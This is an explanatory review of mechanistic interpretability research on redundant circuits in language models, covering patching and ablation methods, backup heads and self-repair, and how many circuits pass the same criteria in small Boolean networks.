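# Redundant circuits in language models and how to tell which one the model uses

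## What a circuit is and what it means for a model to use one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers in terms of the network's own parts. Much of this research studies circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. A typical study picks one narrow task, searches the model for a small circuit that can do it, and then works out what each part does.

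A model can contain several such circuits, so finding one does not show that the model relies on it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found pairs of circuits in one small language model that share hardly any connections, although each performs the same task alone. Circuits that can each do the same task are called redundant. A researcher who finds one may have found the circuit the model normally uses, one of several that all contribute, or one that could do the task but currently contributes nothing.

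### The model as a running sum

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the last word can include information about a name from earlier in the sentence. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

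All these components communicate through one channel, the residual stream. This is a running sum of vectors: a component reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. If *h* is the state of the stream and *f* the component, the new state is *h* + *f*(*h*). Written out over the whole model, and leaving aside some rescaling steps, this gives

final state = token vectors + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs.

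The last matrix converts the final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, each component reads the sum of the token vectors and everything that earlier components have written. One can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first has written, and since the stream keeps everything, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges in GPT-2 small as 32,491, which counts the edges into each head's query, key and value separately. A circuit is a subgraph, usually one with a few per cent of the model's edges or fewer.

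The graph depends partly on what the researcher chooses as nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists whole heads and MLPs, single neurons, or a separate node for every token position as options. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "circuit" as an operational term, whose meaning depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

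### A task and a score

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, so a positive value means the model prefers the right name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Unlike accuracy, the logit difference also shows how strongly the model prefers one name over the other,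 which matters a lot for redundant circuits.

### Patching and ablation

Researchers learn what a component does by changing it and observing the output. The basic experiment is activation patching, in which they copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) start with two similar prompts, one clean and one corrupted. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and store its internal values. They then run it on the corrupted prompt while replacing one value with the stored one, and record how much the logit difference changes. They repeat this for every component of interest.

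Patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects that the text is in English has the same value in both runs, so swapping that value changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt replaces all the names, patching finds every component that handles names, but if it changes only which name is repeated, patching finds fewer components.

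The direction of copying also matters. Copying corrupted values into the clean run, called noising, shows which values are necessary, because the behaviour breaks without them. Copying clean values into the corrupted run, called denoising, shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that produces the right output if either A or B does. When only one of A and B is noised, the other still supplies the right value, so neither seems to matter. Denoising either one restores the output, which reveals both. If C instead needs both A and B, noising each one separately reveals both, while denoising each one separately reveals neither. Most ablation experiments work like noising, so they are weakest when a model has two ways to reach an answer.

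Denoising also has a limitation. A component's clean value already reflects the computation of all the components before it in the clean run, so restoring the answer with that value does not show that the component could have produced the value on its own.

Ablation is the removal of a component or an edge by replacing its signal with something uninformative. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and point out that zero is an arbitrary value, while later components may depend on the signal's usual average.
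- Mean ablation inserts an average over many inputs. This removes what varies, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated.
- Interchange ablation (also called resample ablation) inserts the value from a run on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, on the argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

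Researchers disagree about which kind of ablation to use. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) defend zero ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero, as the strictest test, because a value from another run can still carry traces of the information the experiment was meant to remove. When they applied it to circuits that earlier studies had found by patching, performance fell to nearly random. It is unclear whether the circuits were flawed or the test was too harsh, but a circuit's score means little unless the reader knows which kind of ablation was used.

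Ablating a node silences it for every later component. Ablating an edge is more selective, because one component stops receiving the signal while all the others still get it. In the formulation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node *v* becomes the sum, over all edges from earlier nodes *u*, of

*i* · *z*(*u*) + (1 − *i*) · *z′*(*u*),

where *i* is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it, *z* is the node's output in the current run and *z′* its output on the corrupted input. With every *i* at 1 this is the full model on the clean prompt, and with every *i* at 0 it is the full model on the corrupted one. A circuit lies in between.

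### How search methods choose the edges

Wang and colleagues found their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of 26 attention heads largely by hand, working back from the model's output. Automated methods search the model's whole computational graph.

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, works from the model's output back towards its input, removing one edge at a time. If removing an edge changes the output distribution by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves it out permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. The order of removal is configurable, and when either of two edges would be enough, ACDC removes the one it tries first and then has to keep the other.

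Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge instead of measuring it in thousands of separate experiments. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change in that value. They then keep the edges with the largest results. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every edge, but when they checked it on a small model, the estimates matched real patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27).

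Hanna and colleagues refined EAP into EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input; five points were enough. Averaging helps because the gradient at the clean input can be near zero even when a larger change would matter a great deal.

Edge Pruning, described by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, finds a circuit by training a mask for each edge while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A mask is a number between 0 and 1 that blends the edge's clean and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together so that few edges remain and the output stays close to the full model's. At the end, each mask becomes either 0 or 1.

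DiscoGP, by Yu and colleagues, also learns masks, on individual weights as well as edges, but it replaces whatever it removes with zero. Its training objective rewards circuits that are small, that reproduce the model's answers, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

Each of these methods returns one subgraph per run. ACDC decides whether to keep each edge based on which edges it has already removed, EAP and EAP-IG score the edges separately, and the two mask methods evaluate them jointly. None of them searches for a second circuit unless a researcher changes the set-up.

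### The criteria for a good circuit

Faithfulness is the most common measure of success. It expresses how closely a circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues put it on a common scale: if the full model scores *b* on clean inputs and *b′* on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores *m* has a faithfulness of

(*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*).

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and a value of 0 means it does no better than the model without the relevant information. Wang and colleagues used a somewhat simpler measure, on which their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

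A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce that behaviour with everything else ablated. It is necessary if ablating it alone makes the behaviour fail. Faithfulness measures sufficiency but not necessity, because the test ablates the other parts of the model that might have produced the behaviour without the circuit.

Completeness is meant to close that gap. A complete circuit leaves out nothing that could also produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues explain the need for it with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. Each circuit by itself is perfectly faithful, and yet an account that names only one has missed half of the mechanism. Their test removes the same set of parts *K* from the circuit *C* and from the whole model *M* and compares what is left:

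|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|,

where *F* is the mean logit difference. For a complete circuit the gap is small whatever *K* one picks. If *C* is one of the twin circuits and *K* is all of it, nothing remains of *C* while the model carries on with the other twin, and the gap is large. The number of possible sets is far too great to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads turned up only small gaps in their IOI circuit. A greedy search that deliberately looked for bad cases found one of 3.09, against a full logit difference of 3.56.

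Yu and colleagues use a simpler definition of completeness, under which a circuit is complete if the model fails once the circuit is removed. This tests whether the circuit as a whole is necessary. The two meanings of completeness are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

A circuit is minimal if no part of it can be removed without loss. In Wang and colleagues' test, a component passes if there is some set of other parts whose prior removal makes the component matter. By that rule, the two twins together are minimal, because each becomes essential once the other is gone. Under the simpler rule of removing one part and looking for damage, the pair is not minimal, but either twin alone would be. Heimersheim and Nanda add that much of the literature claims only to have found a sufficient circuit, not the smallest one.

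### Able to do the task, or in use

All these criteria rest on runs in which something has been removed, whereas a model uses a circuit if the circuit contributes to the output in an ordinary, unmodified run. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a long-standing example of this difference from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same time and either would have been enough, the breaking is overdetermined, meaning that both rocks cause it even though removing one would change nothing. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle. In both cases the bottle still breaks if one child stays home, so knowing only that result is not enough to tell which case occurred.

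The same ambiguity appears in a language model with two routes, A and B, to the right answer. Suppose the logit difference is −2 without either route, and the model answers correctly if the final difference is above 0. In model 1, each route always adds 3. In model 2, route A adds 3, and route B adds 3 only if A is ablated. Route B in model 2 resembles the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which start contributing to the answer after an ablation.

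| Run | Logit difference, model 1 | Logit difference, model 2 | Answer in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 1 | right |
| Route A removed | 1 | 1 | right |
| Route B removed | 1 | 1 | right |
| Both removed | −2 | −2 | wrong |

The two models have the same accuracy as each other under every possible removal. In both, either route is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. But only model 1 uses route B, because in model 2 that route adds nothing when both routes are intact.

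The two models differ in the intact run, where the logit difference is 4 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. A researcher who measures logit differences will therefore notice that model 1 loses 3 points when either route is removed, and can infer that both were contributing. The measure helps less with model 2, where the logit difference stays at 1 whether the researcher removes A, because B then compensates, or removes B, because B was inactive. Since the two results are the same, they don't show that only A was contributing. To find that out, the researcher has to measure what each route adds while the model is intact, which is 3 for A and 0 for B.

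The accepted criteria do not solve this problem, and faithfulness even scores the idle route higher than the routes in use. With −2 as the corrupted baseline, each route of model 1 has a faithfulness of (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, although both are in use. Each route of model 2 has a faithfulness of (1 + 2) / (1 + 2), or 1, although one is idle. A circuit can thus have low faithfulness because it is only one of several contributors, and it can have high faithfulness while contributing nothing.

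Wang and colleagues describe a complete circuit as one that contains everything the model uses, but their completeness test detects whether another part of the model could do the task. If the proposed circuit is route A, removing A leaves the circuit at −2 and the model at 1, a gap of 3, in both model 1 and model 2. The test result is correct in both cases, but adding B to close the gap would be right for model 1 and wrong for model 2 as an account of the ordinary run. Minimality cannot settle the matter either, because A alone and B alone both pass under the plain rule with accuracy as the measure.

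A model can use a component that makes it worse at a task. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that make the model less likely to predict the correct name on IOI sentences. The model would do better on the task without them, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would probably leave them out, even though they affect the output when the model runs normally.

How often real models resemble either case is an empirical question. In 2024, Mueller thought that several causes of one effect in a network would often add up, as in model 1, so that removing any one of them would have a measurable effect. He also describes a harder case, in which two neurons feed a third and either one alone brings it almost to its maximum. Both are active in the intact run, and removing one barely changes the result. Even the logit difference would hardly move, and an ablation study might well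 dismiss both neurons. At the time, Mueller knew of documented cases of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. Chen and colleagues now maintain that models have many circuits for one task during normal operation, and that ablation does not create them. However, their standard evaluation runs each circuit with all other edges set to zero. This corresponds to the rows in the table above where one route is missing, and the two models agree in those rows.

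*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, uses the term non-identifiability for the general problem of several incompatible explanations fitting a system equally well. It distinguishes two sources of the problem. When the data are too thin to choose between explanations, researchers can restrict which explanations they accept, for instance by requiring small ones. When the model really has several sufficient pathways, the paper recommends testing the system further, typically with better-targeted interventions. Redundant circuits are a problem of the second kind, whereas preferring small circuits is a remedy for the first.

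## What other parts do when a component is removed

Researchers first noticed redundancy in language models when they removed components they thought were essential and the model still gave the right answer. Studies from 2022 to 2024 established the pattern, and work from 2026 has revised the explanation.

These studies compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the right answer's score in the final sum, ignoring whatever later components do with that output. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the component and let all later components recompute. If no later component responds to the ablation, the two effects are equal in size. If the total effect is smaller, later components have made up the difference.

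### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, three name mover heads write most of the answer. In the example sentence about Mary and John, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check whether they had missed any heads of this kind, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

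They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, this time with the name movers ablated. They kept the eight strongest and called them backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. All eight did little to move the right name to the output until the name movers were ablated.

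In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a much larger model. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

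Late MLPs also compensated. In the intact model they lower the score of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with the depth of the ablated layer. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from this change in the MLPs.

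Both studies used narrow tasks, but in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on general text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If they ablate a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

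For each attention head, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied too much to summarize as a single percentage. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token, while on another it could be larger than the head's whole contribution, and the model did better there without the head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

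### Suppressing heads that fall silent

Some of the compensation comes from components that were working against the answer. The two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's score, called negative name movers, are an example. The process runs as follows:

1. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream.
2. The negative heads read the stream, attend back to "Mary" in the sentence and lower its score.
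3. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads no longer receive the signal that directs them to "Mary", and their suppression weakens.
4. The answer has lost the name movers' support, but it has also lost part of the opposition.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested the third step. They replaced only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences with three unrelated names. The two negative heads then attended about equally to the two names, with differences in attention of 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other.

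Rushing and Nanda found single neurons that also cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no other part of the model has replaced the head's contribution. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

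### Later heads that take over

Backup heads need a different explanation because their own support for the answer grows. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component writes a signal into the residual stream that a name has to be moved. The first head that can move the name does so, and probably also writes a signal that the name has been moved. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains but the second is missing, so a later head with the same ability moves the name.

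They offer some evidence for this. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. The same heads also move names in some ordinary text, so their role as backups is specific to IOI sentences. However, Rushing and Nanda report that heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups. They present the idea as speculative.

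*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied retrieval heads, a broader class of heads that find the answer name and raise its score. Ablating these heads completely made the backup heads contribute more. But when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from what the backup heads read, the backup heads' contribution stayed the same or fell slightly. This makes it less likely that a signal read directly from the retrieval heads normally holds the backup heads back, because removing that signal should have made them contribute more. The backup heads probably respond to a change that reaches them through other components.

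### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Compensation can also occur without any other component changing its output. Before the last matrix converts the residual stream into logits, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length as a vector. A head that supports the answer usually writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing it reduces that length. The model then divides by a smaller factor, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

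For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S′*) · change in direct effect.

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale restores 38% of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

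When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling factor shrank on 91% of tokens if the replacement came from other text, and on all tokens if it was zeros. They estimate, as a rough indication, that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across models. Researchers can exclude the rescaling by holding the factor at its original value during the ablation.

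### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta and colleagues separated these mechanisms on IOI sentences. They write the loss at the output as

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*,

where *D* is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, *R* is the gain from suppressing heads that suppress less, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads. The model made up for 0.97 of the lost logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

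They then compared six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. To measure the effect of the responding heads' changes, they repeated the ablation while holding those heads at their outputs from the intact run. The table gives the results for three of the models, in logits. A negative loss means that the ablation strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

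| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss when all parts can respond | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smaller models compensated fully. In Pythia-410M, weaker suppression made up for most of the damage. In Pythia-1B, it made up for less, and extra support from other heads covered roughly the rest. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. This model applies much less suppression to begin with, around 5% of its logit difference compared with 25% in Pythia-410M, so weakening that suppression can restore less. Its backup heads still limit the damage, but their effect is spread over many heads. It took 34 heads to cover most of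 the response, compared with one in Pythia-1B. Compensation also declined with size in OPT, another model family, but only on IOI sentences, so it would be risky to assume that compensation is equally weak for other tasks in large models.

### Is self-repair a response at all?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that components switch on when another is removed. They argue that the later components were already coupled to the removed one, and that ablation only reveals the coupling.

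To test this, they changed the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carry over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons from their value on one statement towards their value on its opposite, and measured what a later component contributed at each step. The position is *λ*, which is 1 in the clean run, 0 halfway and −1 after a full swap. The contribution roughly followed a straight line,

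*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons and *γ* is the strength of the coupling. A component that waits for a loss before it switches on would give a flat line followed by a bend. Lines fitted at three positions predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the verdict as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

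This is good evidence against a threshold, at least for the components they selected. It is weaker evidence about what a backup head does in the intact model. If own is 1 and *γ* is −1, the contribution is 0 in the clean run, 1 halfway and 2 after a full swap. A head that contributes nothing in the clean run therefore fits the formula as well as one that opposes the answer. Telling them apart requires the contribution in the clean run (*λ* = 1) as well as the slope. That contribution was negative for the example neurons that Ahmad and colleagues present in detail, so these neurons were already opposing the answer before the swap. One neuron in Mistral went from −1.5 in the clean run to +3.2 at the far end of the scale.

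They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, which differs from Rushing and Nanda's result. The experiments are not directly comparable, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite need not shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

Other work supports the view that components oppose each other during ordinary operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on normal text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Interventions showed that the strength of the later layer's correction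 depends on the earlier layer's output. Removing the earlier layer should therefore weaken the correction too, and part of the result will look like repair.

### Does dropout explain backups?

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a technique used in training GPT-2. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them, which would encourage backups to form.

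Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it and shows the Hydra effect. Dropout could still have increased the number of backups in GPT-2, but none of these studies tested this by training the same model with and without it. Dropout may even suppress the corrections between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues did not find these corrections in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and they suggest that the dropout in those architectures may be the reason, but this is a guess based on only two model families.

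McGrath and colleagues wondered whether training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness even without deliberate dropout. Gupta and colleagues propose that suppressing heads may exist to correct an overshoot, in which case repair is a side effect. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during training, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether they are linked. None of these proposals explains every kind of compensation, and more than one could be true.

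### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Compensation of this kind makes it hard to find every member of a circuit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the problem in terms of how several components, the senders, affect a later one that reads them, the receiver. They distinguish three cases:

- In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all its senders are intact.
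- In an OR gate, one intact sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately and the contributions add up.

With two senders, removing or restoring a single edge changes the receiver's activity as follows.

| Gate | Clean run, then remove one edge | Corrupted run, then restore one edge |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0, edge found | 0 → 0, edge missed |
| OR | 1 → 1, edge missed | 0 → 1, edge found |
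| ADDER | 2 → 1, edge found | 0 → 1, edge found |

Removal misses the edges of an OR gate because the other edge can still produce the output, and restoration misses the edges of an AND gate because the other edge is still missing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. They classify edges that only removal finds as AND, edges that only restoration finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, or the comparison will misclassify some ADDER edges.

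The classification was checked on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Removing one edge labelled OR had little effect on the output. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second ADDER edge added considerably to the damage.

Most search methods test components by removing them, so they tend to find only some members of an OR gate. ACDC keeps only one member of each gate, and edge attribution patching can miss every member, since each looks dispensable while the others are intact.

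The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Disabling the task requires removing every OR and ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

The gates describe how a model responds when components are removed, not which components it uses when intact. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, give an example in which either of two nodes, B1 and B2, can do one part of a task, but B1 normally inhibits B2. If B1 is removed, B2 takes over. Removing either node alone therefore leaves performance unchanged and removing both causes a failure, as in an OR gate, even though B2 does not contribute in the intact model. A circuit without B2 fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which Niels and Iván consider a debatable design choice. Including B2 makes sense for predicting what happens after damage, but it gives a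 misleading picture of how the intact model does the task.

### What removal can show, and what it means for deleting a capability

A component can be in use even if removing it has little effect. The retrieval heads in Pythia-1B added 0.80 logits to the right answer, yet the model's preference for that answer grew when Gupta and colleagues ablated them. The preference fell, by 0.82, only when they also held the backup and suppressing heads at their original outputs. Holding later components fixed in this way is a useful check whenever an ablation appears to have no effect.

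When another component takes over after an ablation, this shows that it can do the work in the ablated model. It doesn't show whether the component was already in use, since an idle head may become active or a contributing head may contribute more. The two-route example in the previous section had the same ambiguity, which can be addressed in the same way, by measuring the component's contribution in the intact model.

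Deleting a faithful circuit may do little to remove a capability, such as a dangerous one, from a model, because the circuit can leave out all but one edge of every OR gate. In GPT-2 small, ablating all three heads that write the answer reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Chen, Jin and colleagues found an IOI circuit of just three edges, and after removing any one of them, they could still find other circuits that did the task well.

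Other parts of the model can also compensate when weights are changed permanently. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The same study found that compensation on this task weakens as models get larger, so a test on a small model is weak evidence about a larger one.

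A more thorough approach would be to delete the circuit, find whatever has taken over, delete that too, and repeat until the model can no longer do the task. Each round is likely to damage more than the targeted capability. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also move names in ordinary text, so deleting them to stop the model from solving IOI sentences would probably damage its handling of names elsewhere.

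## Checking every possible circuit in very small networks

Researchers can't check how many circuits a search of a language model has missed, because there are too many possible subsets of edges to test. For GPT-2 small, the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can test every subset and count the circuits that meet a given criterion.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

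| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output has 10 edges, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of edges. With three neurons in each hidden layer, there are 18 edges and 262,144 subsets, still few enough for a computer to check. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the explanation of such a network is identifiable, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the criteria interpretability researchers use.

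### Circuit first or algorithm first

An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm, such as "compute OR, compute AND, and output 1 if only the first is true", and a location, meaning which neurons carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues divide existing methods by whether the method starts with the algorithm or the location.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, a researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out the algorithm its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI sentences. The criterion for the first step is circuit error, which measures how far the circuit's outputs depart from the behaviour and is zero for a perfect circuit. The criterion for the second step is mapping consistency, which requires the neurons' values to match the values in the algorithm on every input.

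A made-up circuit shows how several algorithms can pass the second step. Hidden neuron *p* is active if at least one input is 1, hidden neuron *q* is active only if both are, and the output neuron fires if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.5. This circuit computes XOR. A researcher can read the output neuron as "*p* and not *q*" or as "*p* XOR *q*". Both readings are consistent because they differ only when *p* is inactive and *q* is active, which never happens on any of the four inputs. The researcher can also treat an inactive neuron as 1 and an active one as 0. Doing this for *p* turns OR into NOR, and the description of the output neuron changes to match. Making that choice separately for *p* and *q* gives four versions of each reading, so this small circuit has eight consistent interpretations.

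The "what-then-where" strategy starts with the algorithm. A researcher writes down a candidate and searches the network for values that play the part of its variables. The criterion is interchange intervention accuracy, which works as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on one input, but give one of its variables the value it has on a second input.
2. Do the same in the network, copying the values of the neurons that are supposed to represent that variable.
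3. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for other inputs and variables.

The accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted output matches the network's output. The test is a form of activation patching in which each reading of the circuit predicts the result. It is stricter than mapping consistency because it can create combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces. In the made-up circuit, copying *q* from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) leaves *p* inactive and *q* active. The network then outputs 0, as the reading "*p* and not *q*" predicts, whereas "*p* XOR *q*" predicts 1. Over all 32 ways of copying one of the two neurons between inputs, the first reading is always right and the second is wrong twice, which gives the second an accuracy of 0.94.

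Interchange interventions therefore rule out some explanations that satisfy mapping consistency. They do not rule out versions that only swap the labels 0 and 1, but this is harmless because those versions describe the same computation.

### Many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate algorithm and mapping and found that explanations were not unique at any stage. Several circuits had zero error, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. When they started from the algorithm instead, several algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network, and one algorithm could align with several locations. Even under the stricter causal test, some of the explanations that passed were incompatible with one another.

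Finding the same algorithm in multiple locations is the least surprising of these results. If a value passes unchanged from a neuron in the first hidden layer to one in the second, copying it at either point can have the same effect on the output. The algorithm then fits in both places without any real conflict. Incompatible algorithms are a more serious problem because they give different explanations of how the network gets its answer.

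Méloux and colleagues still found more than one valid explanation when they used larger networks, trained for longer, added noise, or trained one network on several functions at once, which might have left less room for alternatives. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who summarize the study, the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with network size.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined more closely when equivalent circuits arise. It also used small perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, and varied their architecture and training. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Training a network to be sparse therefore does not reliably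 give a single explanation.

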